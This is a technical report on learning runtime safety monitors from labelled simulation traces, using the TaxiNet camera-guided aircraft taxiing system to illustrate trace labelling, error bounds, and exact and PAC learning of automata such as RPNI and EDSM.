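# Learning Runtime Safety Monitors from Labelled Traces: Exact Learning and PAC Learning

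## What a learned safety monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a system's observations while the system runs and decides whether to raise an alarm. A safety monitor should raise the alarm early enough for a person or a backup controller to step in before the system violates a safety requirement. Engineers have traditionally built such monitors from a formal specification, but they often cannot do so when the system contains a neural network, because nobody can state in advance the conditions under which the network works. They can instead learn the monitor from recorded runs. They run the system many times, usually in a simulator, and record what the monitor would have observed and whether a violation followed. An algorithm then searches for a program that predicts the violations from the observations.

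Each such record is a trace, a finite sequence of observations from one run or from a window of a run. Only finitely many traces are recorded, and the monitor will encounter others in service. Learning methods differ in what they guarantee about those other traces. Exact learning requires a monitor without error, though authors define "without error" in two different ways. PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", allows a small error and bounds it with high probability.

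### An aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network uses the image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

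Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, put TaxiNet into a flight simulator and ran it more than 4,000 times for 30 seconds each. They varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because some runs started as much as 8 metres off the line, they relaxed the requirement: the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs. In 9.1% it left the runway entirely. (These shares depend on the mix of conditions that the team chose to sample, with rain in a third of the runs, for example.)

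TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where a second runway crosses the first and the markings disappear. Those causes were easy to guess. Its erratic performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the picture is bright and the line is plainly visible. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the problem went away. They also reran the failed cases with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which showed that the controller was sound and all the failures came from the network.

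Retraining helped a good deal. With a new training set of the same size, drawn evenly from the whole range of conditions, 83% of runs met the requirement and 0.6% left the runway. But about one run in six still violated the requirement, and the runway crossing remained a problem. In the tutorial slides *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) conclude that retraining cannot remove every failure, and they use monitors for the rest.

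### Handing over to a safe controller

A monitor is only useful if something happens when it raises an alarm. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Seshia and colleagues credit to work that Lui Sha published in 1998. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) describe its three parts in their tutorial *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. An advanced controller normally runs the system. A safe controller is a certified backup that may perform worse but keeps the system within its safety requirement. A decision module switches from the advanced controller to the safe one, and back again once conditions allow. For TaxiNet, the learned monitor is the decision module, and the advanced controller steers by the network's estimates. The safe controller could stop the aircraft or ask a human to take over; in their simulations, Torfah and colleagues used a simple mock controller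 in place of the human.

This approach doesn't require anyone to prove anything about the network. If the safe controller works and the monitor always calls on it in time, the aircraft stays near the centreline however bad the network is. The approach therefore depends heavily on the monitor, which can miss an alarm and leave the network in control when it is about to fail, or raise a false alarm and take control from a network that was working well. A monitor that raised the alarm all the time would be safe, but TaxiNet would then serve no purpose.

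Engineers first used this design for older systems, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for vehicles and robots that contain large language and vision models. A runtime monitor watches the learned controller, and a verified safe controller serves as the backup.

### Why nobody writes this monitor by hand

Boeing's requirement is a single inequality on the aircraft's true offset from the centreline. A monitor can't check it directly in TaxiNet, because the only offset available on board is the network's estimate, which may be wrong. If a shadow causes the network to output a small offset when the true offset is large, a monitor that compares the estimate with 1.5 metres raises no alarm.

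Safety requirements often depend on quantities that a monitor cannot observe directly. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, point out that requirements for self-driving cars often involve quantities like the exact distance to other traffic. A simulator can provide these exactly, but the car has only camera images, radar returns and its own speed and steering, and there is no simple rule for calculating the exact distance from them.

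The monitor must also predict violations, because even a perfect offset sensor would report one only once it had happened, and the safe controller needs time to act. The prediction horizon is how many steps ahead the monitor must predict a violation. Torfah and colleagues set it according to how long the contingency plan takes.

Predicting a failure requires knowing which conditions lead to it. Torfah and colleagues note that engineers typically understand the requirements on an autonomous system well, but not the environment conditions under which the system meets them. Their example is a network that reads speed signs. It may do well on labelled photographs and still fail in the car, because its accuracy there also depends on the weather and the car's speed. In the TaxiNet study, Boeing deliberately gave the Berkeley team no description of the training images, so that the team could not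 know what gaps they had. Outsiders often lack such information anyway. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, cite limited access to a component's internals and training data as a reason why safety monitors are hard to build.

The remaining option is to look for a pattern in conditions the aircraft can measure reliably, such as its starting position, the time of day and the cloud cover. "Clear sky, after noon" is such a pattern. Nobody would have written it into a specification before the simulations, but a learning algorithm can find it in the data, as one later did for TaxiNet.

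A monitor like this checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish such monitors from out-of-distribution monitors, which reject inputs unlike the training data, and from monitors that look for anomalies in the model's internal states or outputs. A monitor that learns from the outcomes of whole runs is trained to predict harm directly, which is useful because an image unlike anything in the training set can be harmless and a fairly ordinary one can send the aircraft off the runway.

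### The monitor as a function

Write $\Sigma$ for the set of observations that the monitor can receive at one time step, and $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all finite sequences of them, that is, of all traces. A monitor is then a function

$$M : \Sigma^* \to \{\text{alarm}, \text{no alarm}\}.$$

Some monitors compute a number before deciding whether to raise an alarm. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), a monitor maps each trace to a risk between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. A trace is *unsafe* if a violation follows it within the prediction horizon, and *safe* otherwise.

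Skurka and colleagues keep the trace apart from the path, which is the sequence of states that the system really went through. For TaxiNet the path includes the aircraft's true position at every step, and the trace only what reached the monitor. Given a path $\pi$, there is some probability $r(\pi)$ that a violation follows within the horizon. The monitor cannot compute this, because it has the trace $\tau$ and not the path, and many paths can produce the same trace. The best it can do is to average over them. Skurka and colleagues define the ideal monitor as the function on traces with the smallest expected loss, and if the loss is the squared error of the risk estimate, that function is the average

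$$M^*(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\pi) \mid \tau\,].$$

The ideal monitor can still err. Suppose that 100 runs produce the same trace, say a clear sky at 3 pm and a start near the centreline, and that 30 of them end in a violation because skid marks hide the line further on. The monitor has no information about skid marks, so its ideal risk estimate is 0.3 for every run. Whatever the threshold, it gives all 100 runs the same verdict, and so either raises 70 false alarms or misses 30 violations. More data of the same kind would not change this, but a sensor for skid marks would, because it would split the 100 runs into groups with different traces.

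Nesterini and colleagues minimise a cost over both kinds of error. They reject a stricter ideal, in which a trace passes only if every path that could have produced it is safe, as too conservative, because in practice such a monitor would usually reject nearly everything. Torfah and colleagues use "ideal monitor" to mean one that gives each trace its label in the data. No function can do that when two identical traces carry different labels, so the average over paths is the more useful notion.

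A learner does not search through all functions on traces. It searches a *hypothesis class*, the set of monitors it may choose from, such as all decision trees of depth five. Several classes are in common use for monitors:

- A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine with finitely many states that moves from state to state as it reads a trace and accepts or rejects according to where it ends up.
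- A decision tree asks a series of simple questions about the observations, such as whether it is past noon, and gives a verdict at the end of each branch.
- A neural classifier passes the observations through layers of weighted sums whose weights it has learned, and returns a score for "unsafe".

Other monitors are temporal logic formulas, which state how quantities must behave over time, and Markov models, which describe the system's hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them.

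The choice of class has a cost, and Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give a decomposition that makes it visible. They write about neural networks in general, but the sum holds for any learned monitor $M$. Let $\mathrm{err}$ be the share of traces with a wrong verdict, $M_H$ the best monitor in the class, and let $M^*$ raise the alarm when the ideal risk exceeds one half. Then

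$$\mathrm{err}(M) = \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(M) - \mathrm{err}(M_H)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(M_H) - \mathrm{err}(M^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(M^*)}_{\text{Bayes error}}.$$

More traces reduce the estimation error. A richer class of monitors reduces the approximation error, though finding a good monitor in it usually takes more traces. The Bayes error is the error that even the ideal monitor makes, and only better observations reduce it.

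Learners also differ in how they get their traces. In *Information and Computation*, Bartocci, Mateis and Nesterini call learning passive when it works from a fixed set of behaviours. They call it active when the learner uses the system, or a model of it, to generate new behaviours that guide the search. For TaxiNet, a passive learner would start from a finished table of simulated runs. An active learner would choose the next simulation, perhaps a run at 1 pm under cloud, to find out whether the time of day or the shadow causes the problem.

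### What "positive" means

Authors in this field use the word "positive" in opposite senses, which causes confusion. In automata learning, a positive trace is one that the automaton should accept. A safety automaton accepts safe behaviour, so positive means safe, and Seshia and colleagues describe a negative example as one that should raise an alert. Runtime verification follows the same convention. In *Learning What to Monitor*, a positive verdict means that the current execution and all its continuations are good. In classification, however, the positive class is usually the one to be detected, so positive means alarm.

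Nesterini and colleagues use "positive" to mean both safe and unsafe in the same paper. Their positive set consists of safe traces, yet a "false positive" is a safe trace that the monitor flags as unsafe, which follows the classifier's usage. Their definitions apply "true positive" to safe traces that the monitor accepts, while their overview diagram appears to apply it to violations that the monitor detects. A true positive rate of 99% could thus mean that a monitor detects 99% of violations or that it accepts 99% of safe traces. Under the second meaning, a monitor that never raises an alarm would score 100%.

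This report therefore uses the terms safe trace, unsafe trace, missed alarm and false alarm from here on, even where the original papers use "positive" and "negative".

### What exact learning and PAC learning aim at

In one sense, exact learning means finding a monitor that gives the recorded verdict on every trace in the sample. The learner usually also looks for the simplest such monitor. Seshia and colleagues note on a slide that the monitor is perfect on the training set but may overfit, that is, reproduce accidents of the sample, and that its verdicts on other traces are not guaranteed to be correct.

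In the other sense, exact learning means identifying the target monitor, which gives the right verdict on every possible trace, recorded or not. The learner has to ask questions because a fixed sample is rarely enough. A different monitor can match the target on every trace in the sample and still differ from it on other traces. In a membership query, the learner asks for the verdict on one trace of its choice. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete monitor and receives either a confirmation or a trace on which that monitor is wrong. Junges, Seshia and Torfah, in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, apply both kinds of query to runtime monitors and discuss how hard they are to answer for an uncertain system. Torfah and colleagues conflate the two senses of "exact" when they describe the aim as matching the labelled samples but write it as equality with the ideal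 monitor. The two senses are equivalent if the sample contains every possible trace.

PAC learning tolerates some error. The user picks an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the aim is a probability of at least 95% that the learned monitor errs on at most 1% of traces from the distribution that supplied the training data. In the remaining cases, the training sample was unlucky and the monitor may be arbitrarily bad. The *agnostic* variant is often more realistic for safety monitoring, because even the ideal monitor errs. Its target is an error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best monitor in the class, so if the best tree of depth five errs on 4% of traces, the learned tree should err on at most 5%. The number of traces needed can be calculated. In both variants, the error bound applies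 only to the training distribution, so a bound for a TaxiNet monitor trained on runs between 6 am and 6 pm does not carry over to taxiing at night.

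## How simulation runs become labelled traces

Torfah and colleagues define the training distribution of a TaxiNet monitor with a short program in Scenic. In this probabilistic programming language, the user describes an environment with ranges and probabilities instead of fixed values. The expression `Plane at Range(-8, 8) @ Range(0, 2000)` puts the aircraft at a random point up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres down the runway. Other lines sample its heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. These values can depend on each other. For example, when it rains, the program picks from only three of the six cloud types.

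VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for analysing systems with AI components, generates data from the program. It draws one set of values, which Torfah and colleagues call semantic features, starts the X-Plane flight simulator with them and lets TaxiNet steer. There are only a few features, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels, and a person can describe any failure that VerifAI finds, such as "3 pm, no cloud, 6 metres to the left". VerifAI can sample the feature space evenly or use the results of earlier runs to concentrate on regions where failures seem likely.

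VerifAI also checks each run against the system-level requirement. For the monitor study, the aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there. (Fremont and colleagues had used 1.5 metres, so an aircraft that settled 2 metres off the line failed in their study and would pass in this one.) With $d$ for the distance from the centreline, the requirement in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about timing, is

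$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(d < 2.5),$$

where the diamond means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds" and the box means "from then on". VerifAI can evaluate such a formula as a margin rather than a plain yes or no. If the largest offset after the tenth second is 2.1 metres, the margin is 0.4 metres. A negative margin means that the aircraft violated the requirement.

### What the monitor may observe

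The simulator records the true offset, the weather, the network's estimates and much else at each step of a run. Mapping reduces this record to what the monitor will receive in service.

One way to do this is projection, which drops some of the quantities. The true offset must be dropped because no instrument on board measures it. The camera image and the network's estimates are available on board, but Torfah and colleagues suggest dropping them too, since the monitor is meant to judge whether that network can be trusted. A projection can also depend on conditions. For example, the tutorial slides by Torfah and colleagues describe dropping the camera data only when it rains.

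Mapping can also add quantities that filters compute from the history of the run. One example in the slides is smoothing a GPS position. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, applies a variant of the pipeline to a car near a parked car. It subtracts each distance reading from the previous one to get the speed at which the gap is closing. This speed matters because distance alone can't distinguish a stationary car 1 metre from an obstacle, which is in no danger, from a fast car at the same distance, which is in danger.

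The choice of mapping strongly affected the monitor learned for TaxiNet. The first mapper kept only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's initial position and heading. The monitor learned from these data raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, but in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it. A long stretch of black skid marks covers the centreline there, and the mapped data did not show when the aircraft had reached it. When the team added information about skid marks, the new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks. The safe controller brought the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended. The slides list the aircraft's current position as the extra input, which would probably be enough on a runway where the locations of the marks are known.

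### Windows and labels

Segmentation cuts each mapped run into windows of fixed length, with one starting at every step of the run. Without it, every training trace would start where a simulation starts, and the monitor could come to depend on the initial situation or on events that no longer matter. TaxiNet recovers from a small patch of skid marks, so a patch that the aircraft crossed a minute ago should not affect the monitor's current verdict.

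Each window then needs a label that describes the future. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and used a prediction horizon of 5 steps. They labelled a window safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the 10 steps after that horizon. Write $c_s = 1$ if the requirement holds at step $s$ and $c_s = 0$ if not. A window that ends at step $t$ is safe exactly when

$$c_{t+6} + c_{t+7} + \dots + c_{t+15} \ge 8.$$

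For example, the label of a window that ends at step 20 depends on steps 26 to 35. If the aircraft is too far out only at steps 30 and 31, the sum is 8 and the window is labelled safe. A third such step in that range would make it unsafe. A violation at step 23 does not affect this label because it comes too soon for the safe controller to prevent, so any warning of it had to come from an earlier window.

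"The requirement holds at step $s$" can be read in two ways. Taken literally, the formula above covers the whole rest of the run, so one excursion near the end would make it false at every step more than 10 seconds earlier. The worked example instead assumes a check of the 2.5-metre limit at each step, which fits better with the team's stated reason for the 8-of-10 rule, to ignore short violations. Either way, the label is more lenient than the requirement, so a monitor that reproduced every label would still allow the aircraft to exceed the limit for two steps in ten.

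Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and windows are 10 steps long. The first window ends at step 10, and the last window with a complete label ends at step 85. Each run therefore yields 76 labelled windows, and 500 runs yield 38,000. These windows provide far less information than 38,000 independent examples because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten observations.

Other authors label traces differently. Nesterini and colleagues take one trace from each run. They check the whole run against the requirement, remove the last $h$ steps of observations, where $h$ is the horizon, and label the remaining trace with the result. Cluitmans labels each window by the state exactly 10 steps, or one second, after it ends. In his simulator, colliding cars pass through each other, so some windows in which the cars already overlapped were labelled safe because the cars had separated a second later. He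 fixed this by stopping the moving car on contact. A label that covered the whole second, and not just its last step, would also have caught these collisions.

### One trace from 100 runs

Suppose that, after mapping, 100 runs all produce the trace "light cloud, 11 am, start 2 metres left of the line", and 7 of them are unsafe. The training table then contains this trace 93 times with the label "safe" and 7 times with the label "unsafe". An algorithm that must agree with every row cannot handle such a table. Disambiguation replaces the conflicting labels with a single one, and Torfah and colleagues describe a conservative and a quantitative way to do this.

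The conservative rule labels the trace unsafe if any run with that trace is unsafe. A majority rule would label it safe. A third option is to record the probability that a run with that trace is unsafe, 0.07, and apply a threshold later.

| Label | Verdict | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if any run is unsafe | Alarm | 0 | 93 |
| Majority | No alarm | 7 | 0 |
| Probability 0.07, threshold below it | Alarm | 0 | 93 |
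| Probability 0.07, threshold above it | No alarm | 7 | 0 |

The conservative rule's labels depend on how much data the engineers collect. Cluitmans points out that under the strict definition of safe operating conditions, a trace requires an alarm even if only 0.1% of its continuations end in a violation. With 100 runs of such a trace, the chance of seeing at least one violation is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. With 1,000 runs it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. As the data grow, the rule labels more traces unsafe, until the monitor raises an alarm nearly everywhere.

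The majority rule makes the fewest errors on this trace, 7 rather than the 93 that the opposite label would make. But it also erases the 7 unsafe runs from the data, so a trace with a 7% risk looks the same as one with no risk. If a missed alarm is more than about 13 times (93/7) as harmful as a false alarm, the majority label does more harm overall than the opposite label.

A probability label keeps the difference between 7%, 0.1% and 40%, and the engineers can change the threshold later without relabelling anything. But estimating a probability takes many runs. Even with 100 independent runs, the standard error of the 7% is about 2.6 percentage points, and a trace that occurs only once gets an estimate of 0 or 1. The usual solution is to pool similar traces. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the probability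 of a violation follows a logistic function of the observed context, such as the weather and the time of day, and estimate the function's weights from individual runs with yes-or-no outcomes. If the true probabilities don't fit a logistic function well, the estimates will be inaccurate. Their monitor uses these estimates to choose between several learned controllers and a fail-safe one.

Torfah and colleagues give averaging the margins as an example of a quantitative rule, which makes the label depend on how large the violations are. If the 93 safe runs clear the limit by half a metre and the 7 unsafe runs exceed it by 4 metres, the average margin is $(93 \times 0.5 - 7 \times 4)/100 = 0.185$ metres and the trace counts as safe. If the unsafe runs exceed the limit by 8 metres instead, the average is $-0.095$ metres and the trace counts as unsafe, although the number of violations hasn't changed.

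Majority, probability and average labels all depend on how VerifAI sampled the runs. If it searched for failures and produced ten times as many unsafe runs, a trace with 7 unsafe runs and 93 safe ones would instead have 70 unsafe and 93 safe, and its probability label would rise from 7% to 43%. Such a search helps when unsafe traces are scarce, but the probabilities then need correcting before they describe the risk under the Scenic program.

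### The error that remains

No row of the table has both few missed alarms and few false alarms. This is not a weakness of the labelling rules. A monitor is a function of the trace, so it must treat all 100 runs alike. Let $p(\tau)$ be the share of runs with trace $\tau$ that are unsafe. If the monitor raises an alarm on $\tau$, it is wrong on a share $1 - p(\tau)$ of those runs, and if it doesn't, it is wrong on a share $p(\tau)$. It cannot do better than the smaller of the two. Averaging over all traces gives, for every monitor $M$,

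$$\mathrm{err}(M) \;\ge\; \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau)\,\min\{p(\tau),\, 1 - p(\tau)\}.$$

The right-hand side is the Bayes error from the earlier decomposition, and it doesn't depend on the learner or the number of traces. Randomizing the alarm can't lower the error below this bound either, because a monitor that raises the alarm with probability $q$ errs with probability $q(1 - p) + (1 - q)p$, which always lies between $p$ and $1 - p$. The bound is zero only if every trace determines its label.

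A sensor for skid marks could lower the bound. Suppose 10 of the 100 runs are heading for skid marks and 6 of those are unsafe, while 1 of the other 90 is unsafe. The best monitor now raises the alarm on the first group, with 4 false alarms, and stays silent on the second, with 1 missed alarm. It makes 5 errors, compared with 7 for the best monitor without the sensor. Adding an observation can never raise the bound, because monitors that don't use it are still available.

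But missing sensors cause only some of the ambiguity. However good the instruments are, the trace does not include a gust of wind that arrives after the window has ended. Torfah and colleagues add that the data are noisy even for a deterministic system, because the simulator does not behave identically every time and rounding merges different values into one.

Skurka and colleagues measured the effect in benchmarks with a known probabilistic model, which let them compute the ideal monitor. In one benchmark, an aircraft lands while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives only noisy readings of the vehicles' positions. The ideal monitor still missed some collisions. The team's learned monitors, which were designed to overestimate risk, missed fewer than the ideal monitor in nearly all the tests but raised somewhat more false alarms. This is consistent with the bound, which limits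 the total error, so a monitor can still make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other.

### Choosing the window and the horizon

A longer window gives the monitor more information, so by the same argument it can't raise the Bayes error. With a window of one step, a small patch of skid marks and a long one look the same while the aircraft is on them, but ten steps are enough to tell them apart. However, a longer window also makes the monitor harder to learn. One yes-or-no feature such as "on skid marks" gives 2 possible windows of length one and 1,024 of length ten, and the same runs have to cover all of them. Each window also becomes a larger input. Cluitmans uses five features over five steps, so his decision tree has 25 numbers to choose from. With a long window, the monitor also has too few observations at the start of a run to fill it. Cluitmans fills the gap with copies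 of the first observation, as if the car had been standing still. For longer histories, Torfah and colleagues suggest keeping the window short and using a filter to add an estimate of the system's state that summarises what came before.

Trace lengths and horizons vary widely in practice. Skurka and colleagues use traces of 10 to 15 steps with horizons of 5 to 25 steps in their smaller benchmarks, and traces of 125 steps with a horizon of 35 in the two largest. One of the large benchmarks did not finish within 12 hours, and in the other every learned monitor was far from the ideal one. They suspect that learning stopped too early and that violations were too rare, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of window length.

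A monitor can predict every violation correctly and still be useless if its horizon is shorter than the time the safe controller needs to prevent one. In the second of Cluitmans's three driving scenarios, a horizon of one second (10 steps) was long enough. The only collisions were those for which the monitor had raised no alarm 10 steps earlier, and braking prevented the rest.

A horizon longer than the safe controller needs gives it more time to act but makes the prediction harder. More can happen after the window ends that the trace doesn't determine, so values of $p(\tau)$ that were close to 0 or 1 tend to move towards the middle, and the Bayes error usually rises. Monitors that don't learn from labels have the same difficulty. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to extrapolate the system's next states from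 its most recent ones, and let the user set the number of past and predicted states. They can bound the prediction error if the system moves smoothly, but the error term grows the further ahead they predict. A sensible starting point for a learned monitor is therefore the shortest horizon that gives the safe controller time to act, plus a margin for the monitor's own delay.

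## Learning an automaton that agrees with every trace

Suppose disambiguation has left every trace in the training table with a single label. A passive exact learner takes this fixed table and looks for a monitor that outputs the recorded label for every trace. Most theory on this task concerns deterministic finite automata.

A DFA used as a monitor raises an alarm whenever its current state is not accepting. The current state and the next observation determine the next state, so each step takes one table look-up and the monitor stores only its current state. The DFA is *consistent* with the training table if it accepts every safe trace and rejects every unsafe one.

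Consistency alone is easy to achieve. A program that stores every recorded trace with its label is consistent, but it gives no verdict on any other trace. Learners therefore look for the consistent DFA with the fewest states. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is preferable. On this view, a smaller DFA explains the traces better and is more likely to be the right one.

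Counting the possible DFAs partly justifies the principle. There are at most $k^{ak}\,2^k$ DFAs with $k$ states over an alphabet of $a$ observations. With two observations, that makes 5,832 for three states and about $10^{23}$ for ten. Because there are so few three-state machines, one that agrees with hundreds of labels is unlikely to do so by accident. But the number of states is only one measure of simplicity. The rule "raise an alarm if the 20th most recent observation shows skid marks" is short in English, but its smallest DFA has $2^{20}$ states, over a million, because it must track which of the last 20 observations showed skid marks.

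### Seven traces by hand

Let the monitor for TaxiNet receive one of two observations at each step: $c$ for a clear centreline and $m$ for skid marks. Suppose the training table contains seven traces:

- safe: $c$, $m$, $cm$, $mcm$, $mmcm$
- unsafe: $mm$, $mmm$

The learner first builds a prefix tree, a tree-shaped DFA with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace, so traces that begin the same way share a path. This tree has ten states: the start state, $c$, $m$, $cm$, $mc$, $mm$, $mcm$, $mmc$, $mmm$ and $mmcm$. Seven carry a label, but the start state, $mc$ and $mmc$ do not, because no recorded trace ends there. The tree agrees with every label but has no transition for a trace such as $cc$.

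The learner then makes the tree smaller by merging states. A merged state keeps the transitions of both originals. If it now has two different targets for the same observation, the learner must merge those targets as well, since the machine would otherwise not be deterministic. The merge fails if any of these steps joins a safe state to an unsafe one, and the learner then undoes all of it. Going through the states from the shortest prefix to the longest gives the following:

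| Attempted merge | Merge that it forces | Result | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ with start | $cm$ with $m$ | Both safe: accept | 8 |
| $m$ with start | $mm$ with start | Unsafe with safe: reject | 8 |
| $mc$ with start | $mcm$ with $m$ | Both safe: accept | 6 |
| $mm$ with start, then with $m$ | None needed | Unsafe with safe: reject both | 6 |
| $mmc$ with start | $mmcm$ with $m$ | Both safe: accept | 4 |
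| $mmm$ with start, then with $m$ | None needed | Unsafe with safe: reject both | 4 |
| $mmm$ with $mm$ | None | Both unsafe: accept | 3 |

When the learner tries to merge $m$ with the start state, their labels don't conflict, because both are safe. But the merged state would have an $m$-transition to itself, so $mm$, the state reached from $m$ by another $m$, would have to join it too. The merge fails because $mm$ is unsafe.

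Three states remain:

| State | Verdict | Next state on $c$ | Next state on $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No alarm | Start | One mark |
| One mark | No alarm | Start | Two or more marks |
| Two or more marks | Alarm | Start | Two or more marks |

This monitor raises an alarm after two consecutive observations of skid marks and withdraws it when the centreline is clear again. It also gives a verdict on all other traces. For example, it raises an alarm on $ccmm$.

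No smaller DFA agrees with the seven labels. The states $m$ and $mm$ must differ because one is safe and the other unsafe. The start state must differ from both because reading $m$ from the start state gives a safe trace, while reading it from $m$ or $mm$ gives the unsafe traces $mm$ and $mmm$. The three-state machine is also the only one of its size that agrees with the labels. If the table lacked the trace $cm$, a second three-state DFA would fit. It would treat $c$ at the start like $m$ and so raise an alarm on $cm$. A table can therefore have several smallest consistent DFAs that disagree about new traces.

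### Choosing which states to merge

The attempts in the table follow the order used by RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm that Oncina and García published in 1992. RPNI goes through the states in order of prefix length, shortest first. It tries to merge each state with those it has already kept, and accepts the first merge that contradicts no label. If every attempt fails, it keeps the state. RPNI runs in polynomial time and always produces a DFA that agrees with the training table, though not necessarily the smallest one.

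Accepting the first possible merge can produce a wrong automaton when there are few traces. Without $c$ and $cm$, the table has only five traces. The start state then has no label, and RPNI merges the unsafe state $mmm$ with it. The resulting machine has three states and agrees with all five labels, but after four observations of skid marks it is back in a safe state and raises no alarm.

Evidence-driven state merging, or EDSM, chooses more carefully. It compares the possible merges and carries out the one with the most support in the labels. The score of a merge is

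$$\text{evidence} = (\text{labelled states before}) - (\text{labelled states after}),$$

which counts how often the merge joins safe to safe or unsafe to unsafe. In the five-trace table, merging $mmm$ with the start state scores 0, because the start state has no label to agree with. Merging $mmm$ with $mm$ scores 1, so EDSM prefers it, and its machine raises an alarm after four marks. As Heule and Verwer explain, each pair of labels that a merge brings together is a small test that could have refuted it, and the score is the number of tests that the merge has passed.

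EDSM tied for first place in Abbadingo, a 1997 DFA learning competition, where it learned a 500-state DFA over two letters with about 99% accuracy from 60,000 labelled strings. Like RPNI, it always returns a DFA that agrees with the labels, but the DFA may not be the smallest, because EDSM never undoes a merge. Later programs add a search to EDSM. One of them, exbar, tries all sequences of merges that stay within a given number of states and raises the limit when none succeeds, so the first DFA it finds is a smallest one. Its running time can grow exponentially.

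### Identification in the limit

In 1967, E. Mark Gold formalised what a learner can achieve as it receives more and more traces. In his setting, the learner receives an endless sequence of labelled traces in which every possible trace eventually appears, and it may revise its DFA after each one. The learner *identifies the target in the limit* if, from some point on, its DFA is correct and never changes.

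A learner that always outputs the smallest consistent DFA succeeds at this. If the target has $n$ states, only finitely many DFAs have $n$ states or fewer, and some trace eventually refutes each one that behaves differently from the target. Two $n$-state DFAs that behave differently always disagree on some trace of at most $2n-2$ observations. For three states and two possible observations, the 31 traces of length 0 to 4 therefore always suffice, though seven well-chosen ones were enough above. But the learner isn't given $n$, so it can't determine when it has reached the target, and neither can the engineers who install the monitor.

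RPNI also identifies every DFA in the limit, and does so efficiently. Each target has a *characteristic sample* of polynomial size, a set of traces that blocks every wrong merge RPNI would try. Once the table contains these traces, RPNI returns the target, even if more correctly labelled traces are added. The seven traces above form a characteristic sample for the three-state monitor, but would not without $c$ and $cm$.

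The result requires unsafe traces. Gold proved that no learner can identify every DFA in the limit from accepted traces alone. State merging, for example, relies on contradictions between labels to rule out merges. If all the traces are safe, no merge fails, and the smallest consistent DFA has a single state and never raises an alarm.

### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

In 1978 Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some DFA with at most $k$ states agrees with a given table. Running the traces through a proposed DFA is a quick way to check it, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would also give polynomial-time solutions to thousands of other problems that researchers consider intractable. RPNI's guarantee doesn't conflict with Gold's result, because it applies only to tables that contain a characteristic sample, whereas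 an algorithm for Gold's problem must work on every table.

Torfah and colleagues describe exact passive learning as NP-hard when the alphabet is large. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) contains a proof that it is also NP-hard with only two letters, even for tables of labelled traces in which every prefix of a trace has a label too. The proof turns a graph into such a table, with a binary code for each vertex. A sufficiently small consistent DFA exists exactly when $K$ colours are enough to colour the graph so that no two neighbours match. Tables of this kind matter for monitoring because a simulator can label a run at every step. The paper's title refers to a further result, that the problem remains NP-complete even if all the traces are prefixes of one string, that is, if the table comes from a single run.

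Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1989 that even finding a DFA close to the smallest is hard, on the standard assumption that P and NP differ. If the smallest consistent DFA has $n$ states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with at most $n^k$ states, for any fixed $k$. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) also derives a hardness result from graph colouring. In the tables it constructs, two vertices whose traces end in the same state of a consistent DFA are never neighbours. Colouring each vertex by its state therefore gives a valid colouring, so the DFA needs at least as many states as the graph needs colours.

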